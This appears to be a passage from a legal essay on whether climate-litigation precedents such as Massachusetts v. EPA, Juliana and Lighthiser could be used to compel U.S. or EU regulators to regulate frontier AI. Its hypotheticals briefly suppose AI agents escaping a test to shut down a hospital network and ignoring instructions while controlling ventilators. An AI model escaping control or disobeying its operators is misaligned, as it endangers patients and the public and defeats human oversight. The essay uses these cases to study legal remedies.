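### Why Massachusetts could sue

Only one claimant needed standing, and the Supreme Court concentrated on Massachusetts, which owned much of its own coast. According to statements the EPA did not contest, global sea levels had risen 10 to 20 centimetres during the twentieth century, and the sea had begun to cover the state's land. Many other people suffered from the same warming, but Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a widely shared harm can still be concrete.

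The EPA did not dispute that emissions caused warming, but argued that American cars contributed too little to matter and that growing emissions from China and India would cancel out any reduction. Stevens answered that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that a claimant need only show that an order would slow warming, even if it would not solve the whole problem.

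Stevens also relaxed the usual test for two reasons. Congress had given people a right to challenge the EPA's refusals in court, and a claimant with such a right doesn't have to meet the normal standards of immediacy and redressability. In his view, Massachusetts was also entitled to "special solicitude" because it was a state. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, found no basis for treating states more generously and wrote that Congress and the president should deal with such grievances.

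This part of the judgment helps an AI claimant answer the objection that other companies and countries would carry on, but it helps less with showing harm. The majority called the risk of catastrophe "remote" but real. Because Massachusetts was already losing land to the sea, the justices didn't have to decide whether the remote risk would have been enough on its own.

### Greenhouse gases as air pollutants

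The EPA had argued that climate change was too important for Congress to have left it to the agency without saying so. Seven years earlier, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, the Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument and held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under its general power over drugs.

Stevens began with the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant, which includes "any physical, chemical" substance that enters the air. Carbon dioxide is plainly a chemical substance. Tobacco was different because the drug laws would have required the Food and Drug Administration to ban it, whereas the EPA would only limit emissions and would have to consider cost and give manufacturers time. The FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, while the EPA had never disclaimed power over greenhouse gases before 2003.

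Congress had hardly thought about global warming when it wrote the provision. In Stevens's view, this did not matter because Congress had chosen broad words to keep the Act from becoming obsolete as science developed. A claimant who wants to apply an old statute to AI would make the same argument, but would need a statute with words as broad as "any physical, chemical" substance.

### What the Court required of the EPA

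The majority held that the EPA had to base its reasons for acting or not acting on the statute, but did not order it to regulate cars or even to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous. Under the statute, the question is whether a pollutant contributes to dangerous pollution. Whether voluntary programmes work better than rules, or whether rules would complicate diplomacy, is irrelevant to that question. Stevens wrote that the Court had "neither the expertise nor the authority" to evaluate these policies. He largely avoided the separation-of-powers objection because he could reject them as reasons without deciding whether they were wise.

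He treated scientific uncertainty the same way. The EPA could not refuse merely because some doubt remained. But if the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment" about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, the agency had to say so.

Under this passage, an agency may leave the question in the statute unanswered, and so has no duty to regulate, if it explains why the evidence does not allow an answer. The explanation has to be about that question. An agency might meet this requirement by saying that it does not know whether something causes harm, but not by saying that it does not know enough and would rather wait.

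The justices disagreed about which of these the EPA had written in 2003. The majority read the refusal as a preference for waiting. Scalia (2007), writing for all four dissenters, thought the agency had explained at length how uncertain the science was. He was willing to assume that it needed a reasonable basis for putting off a judgment, but he saw nothing in the statute or earlier cases that excluded policy reasons. His reading would let an agency postpone the question because it had more urgent work, while the majority's leaves profound uncertainty as almost the only acceptable reason.

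An agency with a similar duty over AI could use this excuse with more justification than the EPA had. In 2003, scientists understood the mechanism of warming well, and the temperature record supported it. AI experts disagree about whether systems will escape human control and how that would happen. An honest regulator might well conclude that it could not make a reasoned judgment on that danger. It would have more trouble saying so about AI agents breaking into computer systems, because this has already happened.

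The regulator's conduct could also count against it. When the EPA argued that rules for cars would make no difference, Stevens pointed out that the agency strongly supported voluntary cuts in emissions. An agency that had urged AI companies to reduce a risk voluntarily would also struggle to argue that it could not tell whether the risk existed.

### The 2009 finding and its rescission

In December 2009, under a new president, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required it to set standards for new vehicles, and it issued the first ones in 2010. The petitioners had waited more than ten years for a rule, even though they had won in the Supreme Court and the new administration agreed with them.

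On 18 February 2026, the EPA published a rule that rescinded the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the agency argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

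When the EPA proposed the rescission in August 2025, it also argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. It relied on a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. A federal judge in Massachusetts later ruled that the group had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. Harvard EELP does not list uncertain science among the grounds for the final rule. The EPA could have tried to show that the uncertainty was "so profound" that it could no longer make a judgment, but it argued mainly that it lacked legal authority.

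A ruling that the EPA lacks authority would also have a more lasting effect. A later administration can reassess the science, but, as Harvard EELP points out, it could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act if the courts held that Congress never gave the EPA that power.

The agency cites two newer judgments to get around the 2007 one, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

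Reason's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) finds this unpersuasive, although its author once drafted a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defending the EPA's present view of the Act. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2007, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that earlier interpretations of statutes still stand. This seems right for the lower courts, which cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court could overrule its 2007 decision, and all five justices in that majority have left the Court.

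Health and environmental groups challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit on the day the EPA published it, as did eighteen young people whose case relies mainly on constitutional rights. A coalition of 24 states, cities and counties followed in March. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records that federally recognised tribes and other nonprofits filed their own petition in April. Two groups of challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider because it had relied on technical analyses produced after public comment closed.

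The rescission remains in force for now. On 5 October 2026 a D.C. Circuit panel refused the young people's request to suspend it during the case, as Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*. The judges said only that the request did not meet the strict conditions for a suspension, according to the *Venner v. EPA* page of Our Children's Trust, which represents the young people. At the beginning of December that page still listed the schedule for arguments on the merits as not yet set. Harvard EELP expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court (*Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026).

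The outcome could also affect claims against companies. The nuisance claims in *American Electric Power* failed because the EPA had power over emissions. Harvard EELP notes that if the EPA persuades the courts that it has no such power, industry could face nuisance suits.

### Actions that a court cannot compel

*Massachusetts v. EPA* concerned an agency's refusal to make a rule. Claimants have had less success when they complained that an agency was generally failing at its job or not enforcing its existing rules.

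In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued the federal Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah. Congress had required the bureau to keep that land suitable for preservation as wilderness. The groups relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agencies, which lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a claimant must show that the agency "failed to take a discrete agency action that it is required to take". Congress had required the bureau to achieve a result but had not specified any particular step, and the justices did not want judges to supervise the bureau's daily management of the land.

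Under this test, a court could do little to enforce a statute requiring an agency to "ensure that advanced AI remains safe", but it could enforce a duty to publish a testing standard by 1 July 2028. Lawmakers who worry that future governments will neglect AI safety should therefore write specific duties with deadlines, even if general ones sound more ambitious.

Enforcement is even harder to compel. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review a decision not to enforce. An agency with limited staff has to choose which violations to pursue, and judges are poorly equipped to make that choice. Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines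 to follow. The Court also left open whether it would review a policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities.

*United States v. Texas* (2023) added an obstacle to standing. Texas and Louisiana objected that the Biden administration arrested too few of the immigrants whom federal statutes said it "shall" arrest. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the states could not sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, found no tradition of courts ordering the executive to arrest or prosecute more people. He distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* because it concerned a petition for rulemaking that a statute expressly allowed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, noted that the majority had not mentioned "special solicitude" for states and suggested that lower courts leave the idea alone.

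So a claimant who wants AI regulated should ask the agency for a rule. If Congress required safety tests before release and an agency let one company skip them, a court would probably refuse to make the agency prosecute. The court would be more likely to review the agency's denial of a petition for a rule on how companies must conduct the tests.

### Rules by a date

Courts do sometimes set agencies a deadline, even where Congress has not. American judges usually apply six considerations from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), which lawyers call the TRAC factors. In that case consumer groups complained that the Federal Communications Commission was taking too long to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. In somewhat simplified form, a court considers the following:

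- An agency must decide within a time governed by a "rule of reason".
- A timetable or other sign of urgency in the statute helps to determine what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- A court should consider what other work the agency would have to postpone.
- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
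- The agency need not have acted in bad faith.

Judges applying these factors tolerate long delays. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit gave the federal energy regulator 45 days to answer a petition about dams and endangered fish, but only after the petition had gone unanswered for more than six years, a delay the court called "nothing less than egregious." Even a statutory duty to act does not guarantee speed. *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* (Dreid, 2026) describes a pending claim that the EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards that the Clean Air Act requires for all types of incinerators.

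*In re A Community Voice* (2017) shows how far a court may go. In 2009 health and environmental groups petitioned the EPA to tighten its 2001 standards for household dust and paint containing lead, which can damage children's brains. The agency agreed that year to begin work. By 2016 it had not proposed a rule, so the groups went to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The EPA then asked for about six more years.

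Two of the three judges found this unreasonable. They ordered the agency to propose a rule within 90 days of their decision becoming final and to finalize it a year later. The dissenting judge thought the EPA had no clear duty to revise the standards, but the majority found one in the lead-paint statutes and in the EPA's promise to act on the petition.

This is an order as to result, since the court set the deadline and left the numbers to the agency. In 2019 the EPA lowered the hazard level for dust on floors from 40 to 10 micrograms of lead per square foot. The groups sued again because they thought the new level was too high, and in 2021 the same court agreed that the EPA had wrongly considered whether a lower level was practical.

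The case over lead standards was favourable to the claimants in ways that an AI case would not be. The EPA accepted that its standards were out of date, and doctors could measure lead in children's blood. Even so, the groups waited ten years from their petition to the new standards, and AI developers would replace their models many times in that period.

### Which American statutes a claimant could use

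No federal statute gives an agency a duty over frontier AI comparable to the EPA's duty over vehicle emissions, so a claimant would have to argue that a law Congress wrote for something else covers AI.

The Toxic Substances Control Act offers petitioners the most favorable procedure. Anyone may petition the EPA for a rule, the agency has 90 days to answer, and if it refuses or doesn't answer in time, a judge can consider the evidence afresh. But the Act covers chemical substances. The EPA treats some genetically engineered microorganisms as chemicals, so someone could conceivably petition for a rule on pathogens that people might create with a model's help. That rule would regulate the organism rather than the model.

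The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies more directly to frontier AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used it to restrict exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models, though it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. However, Congress exempted decisions under this Act from the ordinary provisions on judicial review, so a claimant could not use the usual route to challenge a refusal to regulate.

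President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, that made developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act gives its powers to the president, whom the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover, and nothing obliges him to use them for AI.

One recent law does contain the kind of duty that courts enforce. In 2022 Congress required the federal cybersecurity agency to write rules making operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. The agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025. A court could compel the late rule without deciding anything about AI. The rule would help the government learn about attacks by AI agents, but only after they happened.

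The Federal Trade Commission Act is the broadest candidate, and no other general statute gives a claimant a better starting point. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) make rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, including requirements meant to prevent them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Releasing a dangerous AI model could meet this definition.

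### A petition to the Federal Trade Commission

Suppose a state and a consumer group petition the FTC for a rule barring companies from releasing a frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested whether the model can evade human control or help make biological weapons.

The Administrative Procedure Act gives them, like any interested person, a right to petition. If the FTC does not answer, they can eventually ask a court to apply the TRAC factors. The danger to human life would count in their favour. The FTC would reply that Congress set no timetable and that it has many other cases. A court would be unlikely to intervene after one year. After five or six, it might order the FTC to answer, but the FTC could still refuse the petition.

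If the FTC then refuses, the claimants need standing to challenge the refusal, and the state has to show an injury comparable to Massachusetts's loss of coastline. If an AI agent that escaped from a test had shut down the state's hospital network for a week, the state would have suffered a concrete injury. It would still have to show that another attack was likely and that independent testing would reduce the danger. It could cite *Massachusetts v. EPA* to argue that the rule need not cover every developer in the world. This injury would support a claim about escaping agents much better than one about biological weapons.

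The claimants would next have to deal with the FTC's reasons for not acting, which might be that the science is too uncertain, that fraud cases are more urgent, and that the president prefers light regulation. The EPA lost with similar reasons in 2007 because the Clean Air Act says it "shall" regulate once it has made a finding. The FTC Act says the Commission "may" make rules, so the FTC can choose its priorities much more freely.

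Later, in *WildEarth Guardians v. EPA* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let even the EPA refuse to begin regulating pollution from coal mines because its budget was limited and it wanted to deal with larger sources first. The FTC would probably only need to explain that other work came first. It must also judge whether an injury is "likely" and weigh it against the technology's benefits. Uncertainty would therefore help the FTC too, because judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions.

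The claimants would face the most serious difficulty if the FTC answered that it lacked the power, because of the major questions doctrine. *West Virginia v. EPA* concerned the EPA's Clean Power Plan, which aimed to reduce emissions by moving electricity production from coal to gas and renewables. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that these words were too vague to provide the "clear congressional authorization" required for such a large decision. The majority was also suspicious because the EPA had found a new power in a rarely used provision after Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt a similar programme.

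Much of this applies to the petition. A rule that decided which AI models Americans may use would have enormous economic significance. Congress wrote the ban on unfair practices in 1938 with ordinary commerce in mind, and it is now debating AI bills but has not passed one. The claimants would answer that requiring tests before sale is a familiar form of consumer protection, and that "unfair" is deliberately broad. They would also cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where broad words were enough to give the agency power. But the Court has since become more demanding, and I expect that the FTC's decision that it lacks the power would survive.

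The doctrine is a greater obstacle for claimants than for regulators. A willing agency can at least adopt a rule and defend its reading of the statute. These claimants would have to ask a court to find a new power in an old law and order an agency to use it when the agency denies having it.

A narrower petition would stand a better chance. The claimants could ask for a rule requiring companies that advertise safety tests to carry them out as described and publish the results. Stopping deceptive claims is the FTC's traditional work, so the major questions doctrine would be less of a threat. But a company could comply by promising less, and the rule would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

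If the claimants won on either petition, the court would normally send the matter back to the FTC for a new decision with better reasons. The FTC's reasons about priorities and presidential policy would become open to the same attack as the EPA's reasons in 2003 if Congress passed an AI statute modelled on the Clean Air Act. Under such a statute, an agency "shall" set standards for any model it judges may endanger the public.

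### An action against the European Commission

EU law has no major questions doctrine, and the AI Act expressly covers frontier models. A claimant in Europe therefore has less trouble showing that the Commission has the necessary power. The difficult part is showing that the Commission must use it.

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows lawsuits against EU institutions that unlawfully fail to act. Suppose the Netherlands believes that a model on the European market can help people make biological weapons. Before suing, it must call on the Commission to act, for example by restricting the model. The Commission then has two months to define its position. If it doesn't, the Netherlands has another two months to sue. A refusal counts as defining a position, so the Netherlands could no longer sue for failure to act and would have to ask the court to annul the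 refusal under Article 263.

Member states can bring either action without showing a personal interest. A campaign group would usually fail the stricter test for private claimants, because the decision would be about somebody else's model. A company that builds its products on the model may have a better chance. The AI Act gives such companies a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but it is unsettled how much they could demand from a court if the office did nothing.

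Even the Netherlands would probably lose on the merits. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" evaluate a model and "may" request that its provider restrict or withdraw it. In *Star Fruit v. Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company could not use the action for failure to act to make the Commission pursue a member state for breaking EU law, because the Commission had discretion whether to begin such proceedings. The AI Act's "may" suggests similar discretion, and the result would resemble *Heckler v. Chaney*.

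A legal claim over a missing rule can succeed if legislation requires the rule. An EU regulation required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and said it first had to assess the economic impact of different criteria. Sweden sued, and in *Sweden v. Commission* (2015) the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. The obligation was clear and had a deadline, and the regulation did not make it depend on an impact assessment.

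The AI Act contains one duty of this type that matters for frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the rules on systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission "shall" amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, a member state could argue that the Commission had to lower the threshold. A lower threshold would require more developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models, which is preventive regulation.

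This claim is weakest on the words "when necessary". Sweden could rely on a fixed deadline, but here the judges would have to decide whether the technology had changed enough to make an amendment necessary, and they would probably give the Commission wide latitude. They also could not set the new threshold themselves. In an action for failure to act, the court declares that the institution has broken the law, and the institution must then take the measures needed to comply. After losing to Sweden, the Commission adopted the criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals in September 2017, nearly four years after the deadline.

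## Juliana v. United States: a constitutional claim for a federal plan

A claimant who can't find a statute that requires regulation can turn to the constitution. In August 2015, 21 people aged between 8 and 19 sued the president and federal agencies over climate change in a federal court in Oregon. An environmental organisation and the climate scientist James Hansen, who represented future generations, joined them. They argued that the government had violated their constitutional rights, rather than a statute, by permitting and subsidising fossil fuels for decades although it knew the danger.

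According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the claimants asked the court to end this support and to make the government prepare a plan to "phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess atmospheric CO2". Their experts thought atmospheric carbon dioxide had to fall to 350 parts per million, and by 2020 it was above 410. The government would choose the measures, subject to the judge's approval. The claimants were asking for an order as to result, addressed to most of the federal executive. A claimant who wanted a national plan for keeping advanced AI under human control would be asking for much the same kind of order.

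### The right to a habitable climate

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". American courts have held that this clause also protects some rights that are not listed in the constitution, such as the right to marry. In November 2016 Judge Ann Aiken refused to dismiss the case and recognised a new such right, to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life".

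Aiken limited this right to climate change severe enough to kill people, shorten lives, cause widespread damage to property, threaten food supplies and transform the planet's ecosystem. It did not cover pollution in general. She also allowed a claim that the government had created a danger by failing to regulate private emitters.

A lawyer could adapt Aiken's reasoning to AI, since people need to be alive to enjoy any other right. But the Supreme Court has since made unwritten rights harder to establish. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Court required such rights to be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". A right to protection from advanced AI has no such history. The claimant could rely on the word "life" instead, but would have to show that the government was taking lives, not merely failing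 to save them.

The government tried several times to stop *Juliana* before trial. In 2018 the Supreme Court turned down one request as premature but called the breadth of the claims "striking". Later that year Aiken reluctantly let the government appeal early.

### Injury and causation

On 17 January 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the district court must dismiss the case. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, accepted most of what the claimants had argued. He found little basis for denying that the climate was changing at an increasing pace, and the government largely did not dispute the facts. Government officials had warned of the danger as early as 1965, and in 1983 the EPA had called a "wait and see" policy extremely risky.

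The government argued that the claimants had to use the Administrative Procedure Act. Hurwitz disagreed because the claimants were challenging the combined effect of many agency decisions, and the Act does not allow such a challenge. A constitutional claim against a government's whole approach to AI could therefore avoid the rule in *Norton*.

Hurwitz then turned to standing. To find injury, he needed only one claimant with a concrete and personal harm, and he named two. Jaime B. said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home on the Navajo Reservation, and Levi D. had repeatedly evacuated his coastal home because of floods. Their injuries counted even though climate change also harmed everyone else.

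The claimants also had enough evidence of causation to go to trial. The United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and still produced about 15%. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission to extract them. In an earlier case the Ninth Circuit had found the link too weak, but that case concerned only five oil refineries in Washington State.

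A claimant who feared a future loss of control over AI would struggle to reach this point, because they would have no existing injury comparable to a flooded house to show the judge.

### Redressability

*Juliana* failed on redressability alone. Hurwitz doubted, first, that the order would remedy the claimants' injuries. A declaration that the government was violating the constitution might comfort the claimants, but would not by itself reduce emissions. An order to end federal leases and subsidies would not do enough either, because many of the emissions had occurred decades earlier or came from foreign and private sources. The claimants' own experts said the country needed "nearly complete decarbonization", with changes to everything from lighting to aircraft. This evidence showed how serious the problem was, but also that any order narrow enough for a judge to supervise would be too weak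 to solve it.

The claimants replied that the order only had to reduce their injuries to some extent, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Hurwitz distinguished that case because Massachusetts had relied on a procedural right, which relaxes the test. *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries After Juliana* (Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein, 2020) finds this unconvincing, with good reason. The procedural right excused Massachusetts from proving that the EPA would change its mind. It had no bearing on whether lower emissions would help, a question the Supreme Court answered separately. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), a case brought by fuel producers, the Supreme Court said that even one dollar of extra revenue would be enough redress.

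Even without this doubt, the claimants would have lost, because Hurwitz held that a federal court had no power to order the plan. Making the plan would mean deciding how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to replace fossil fuels, and he thought the constitution left those choices to Congress and the president.

The claimants replied that the judge would only order a plan, and the elected branches would decide what to put in it. Hurwitz answered that the judge would later have to decide whether the plan was good enough, and would then be making policy. The supervision could last for decades. He also relied on *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to decide when politicians had gone too far in drawing electoral districts to favour their own party, because it found no clear standard in the constitution. Hurwitz did not think the figure of 350 parts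 per million solved this problem, because it left open how a court order could achieve that level.

An order that specifies a result is therefore less modest than it looks if achieving the result requires changes throughout the economy. A federal plan for AI would involve far fewer companies. It could concentrate on a handful of American developers and still reach a large share of the world's most capable models. But a judge would have more trouble assessing the plan, because there isn't even a benchmark for AI like 350 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

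Hayes and Peltz (2020) point out in *Silver Linings* that the majority could have done more damage by calling climate change a political question, which would have ended constitutional climate claims throughout the Ninth Circuit. The majority instead dismissed the case for lack of redressability, which left room for a claimant who asked for a different order.

### The asteroid in Judge Staton's dissent

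Judge Josephine Staton would have sent the case to trial. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid was "barreling toward Earth". In a footnote, she added that the comparison would be more accurate if the government had also accelerated the asteroid.

Staton argued that the constitution does not permit the government to wilfully destroy the nation, because every right in it depends on the nation's survival. She called this the perpetuity principle. It applies only when the country faces an existential threat that has a point of no return and that the government has helped to create, so it would not cover ordinary pollution, no matter how many people the pollution killed.

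She also required much less of a remedy than Hurwitz did. Since the worst of the injury was still to come, she reasoned, an order that only postponed the point of no return would help the claimants. Nor did she think complexity ruled out a remedy. Federal judges had desegregated schools across the country and ordered California to overhaul its prisons, and both tasks had involved years of supervision and many policy decisions.

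Hurwitz answered that Staton had offered no way to measure how much climate change would amount to wilful destruction of the nation. He added that everyone would suffer equally from the end of the republic, so nobody would have the personal injury that standing requires. Strangely, this second argument implies that if an asteroid were approaching, no American could sue to keep the defences running, because the impact would kill everyone. But Hurwitz was rejecting a claim about the survival of the nation, and he had already accepted that a personal injury still counts when many other people share it. Someone suing over AI would therefore do better to base their claim on the threat to their own life than on the threat to the country.

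The disagreement is about whether a threat to national survival gives judges more power or only makes their mistakes more harmful. Staton's best argument for more power is that the damage would be irreversible. Courts usually leave policy to voters because voters can correct their mistakes later, but they can't vote to restore a coastline after the ice sheets have melted. She noted that 91 years passed between the Emancipation Proclamation and the Supreme Court's decision against segregated schools. That was far too long, but the Court could still put an end to the wrong.

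This is a good reason for a judge to act early and accept partial relief, but it doesn't settle what the judge should order. In the asteroid comparison, everyone agrees on the threat and the defence, so the judge could simply order the government to leave the defences on. Climate change has no single defence, and AI is harder still. Some experts doubt that the threat from AI exists, and others think that research on advanced models is part of the defence. If a judge froze that research in the United States, a less careful developer elsewhere might take the lead.

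A threat to survival thus makes both a mistaken order and a mistaken refusal more harmful. It does not by itself give a judge the power to write or supervise national policy. Staton's argument is stronger in a case closer to her asteroid example. If a statute required an emergency shutdown system for AI and the government began to dismantle it, a judge could order officials to stop without designing a policy.

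### The end of the case and *Lighthiser v. Trump*

In 2021, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Juliana v. United States*. The claimants then dropped their request for a plan and concentrated on a declaration. Judge Aiken let them continue, but on 1 May 2024 a new Ninth Circuit panel ordered her to dismiss the case without another chance to amend their complaint. On 24 March 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which had gone almost ten years without a trial.

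In a newer case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people, including some of the *Juliana* claimants, challenged three executive orders from early 2025 that promoted fossil fuels. They tried to avoid Hurwitz's objections by asking the court to forbid agencies to carry out the orders, instead of asking for a plan.

In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2025), Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana heard two days of evidence in September, and the government called no witnesses. An expert for the claimants estimated that the orders would add 205 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. The government replied that the first figure was less than 1% of the world's energy emissions. On 15 October, Christensen nevertheless found both injury and causation, and thought that an injunction would probably reduce the harm.

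Christensen still dismissed the case because he could not see how to enforce the prohibition. Agencies had made many decisions that favoured fossil fuels, and some of these did not mention the executive orders or also relied on other authority. He would have had to examine every climate-related decision since 20 January 2025 to determine whether it implemented the orders. The claimants wanted to restore the regulations in force on 19 January 2025, which in his view meant ordering the country to return to the previous administration's environmental policy.

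On 2 June 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed the dismissal in *Lighthiser v. Trump* and rejected Christensen's finding on causation, which had favored the plaintiffs. The judges thought it speculative that the executive orders would cause agencies' later decisions, because agencies weigh many factors. If a court blocked the orders, agencies could take similar steps under other laws. The judges did not rule on injury, and their decision is not binding precedent.

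The claimants asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Drew's *Youth climate lawsuit seeks full Ninth Circuit hearing*, they argued, among other things, that the panel had ignored Christensen's factual findings and that other appeals courts allow constitutional challenges to executive orders. The full court declined on 10 August, according to Berg's *9th Circ. Won't Revisit Kids' Suit Over Trump's Energy EOs* (2026). It is unclear whether the claimants then went to the Supreme Court.

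Their lawyer, Julia Olson, overstated the ruling when she claimed in Truthout's *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders* that no circuit court had ever before said it lacked the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. The judges objected to the breadth of the injunction and pointed out that Congress had provided ways to challenge agency actions one at a time. But this alternative is slow, and in Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026), the claimants' lawyers complain that they must proceed agency by agency while the harm grows.

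*Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that, besides the challenge to the EPA's rescission of its endangerment finding, 21 young people have challenged the agency's repeal of limits on carbon pollution from power plants. An AI claimant would probably also have to challenge specific government decisions. A challenge to a single data centre's permit would avoid the objections in *Lighthiser*, which a lawsuit against the president's whole policy of promoting AI would face.

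### *DeShaney* and dangers created by the state

Even with standing, a claimant seeking AI regulation would have to show that the government has a constitutional duty to act. In most cases a private company would cause the harm, and the federal Constitution rarely requires the government to protect people from private parties.

The leading case is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him, but they left the boy in his care. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued the county, and the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the due process clause limits what the state may do to people but does not guarantee them safety from private violence. The state does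 owe protection to people it holds in custody, because they cannot look after themselves.

*DeShaney* makes it very hard to argue that Congress or the president violates the Constitution merely by leaving AI companies unregulated. Since the county had no constitutional duty to protect a boy from a danger it knew about, the federal government is unlikely to have a duty to protect the public from AI risks that are still uncertain.

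Rehnquist also observed that the state had played no part in creating the dangers Joshua faced. From this remark, most federal appeals courts have developed an exception called the state-created danger doctrine, though the Supreme Court has never endorsed it. In *Wood v. Ostrander* (1989), a state trooper arrested a drunk driver at about 2.30 in the morning, had the car towed and left the passenger, Linda Wood, in a high-crime area. She accepted a lift from a stranger, who raped her. The Ninth Circuit let her claim against the trooper proceed.

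In the Ninth Circuit, a claimant must now show that officials took an action that exposed the claimant to a particular danger they would not otherwise have faced. The injury must have been foreseeable, and the officials must have been deliberately indifferent, meaning they recognised the danger and disregarded it. The *Lighthiser* claimants also relied on this doctrine, but they lost on standing before any court ruled on it.

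The American government has taken affirmative steps to promote AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them, which resembles the coal and oil leases in *Juliana*. The Justice Department has also gone to court against Colorado's AI law. Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers, however, would probably not count as an affirmative step. Social workers took Joshua DeShaney into temporary custody and then returned him to his father. Rehnquist held that this left him no worse off than if the state had never acted. A court could say the same about a government that introduces a safeguard and later withdraws it.

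The situation is different when the government interferes with someone else's safeguards. In *Ross v. United States* (1990), a sheriff's deputy stopped lifeguards and divers from trying to save a boy drowning in an Illinois lake, because county policy reserved rescues for official divers. The boy died, and a federal appeals court let his mother sue. A claimant could argue that the federal government does something similar when it blocks a state's AI safety law. The government would answer that asking a court to decide whether a state law is valid is very different from stopping a rescue.

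The claimant would have less trouble showing that officials knew of the danger. The White House wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including by helping people develop biological weapons. But officials who promote AI while testing models for those risks are not obviously indifferent to them.

The requirement of a particular danger would probably defeat the claim. In *Sinclair v. City of Seattle* (2023), a mother sued after someone shot her son in a protest zone that the police had abandoned and the city had supported with barriers and toilets. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the city had made the area more dangerous, but rejected her claim because the danger was no more specific to her son than to anyone else there. A catastrophe that threatened all of humanity would be even less specific to any one plaintiff.

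The exception fits a smaller AI case better. If a public hospital gave an AI agent control of its ventilators after engineers had warned that the agent ignored instructions, the patients would be an identifiable group and the hospital would have put them in danger. The patients might win damages, but their case would not produce a rule for AI developers. Federal promotion of AI does not currently appear to meet the exception.

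### *Held v. Montana*

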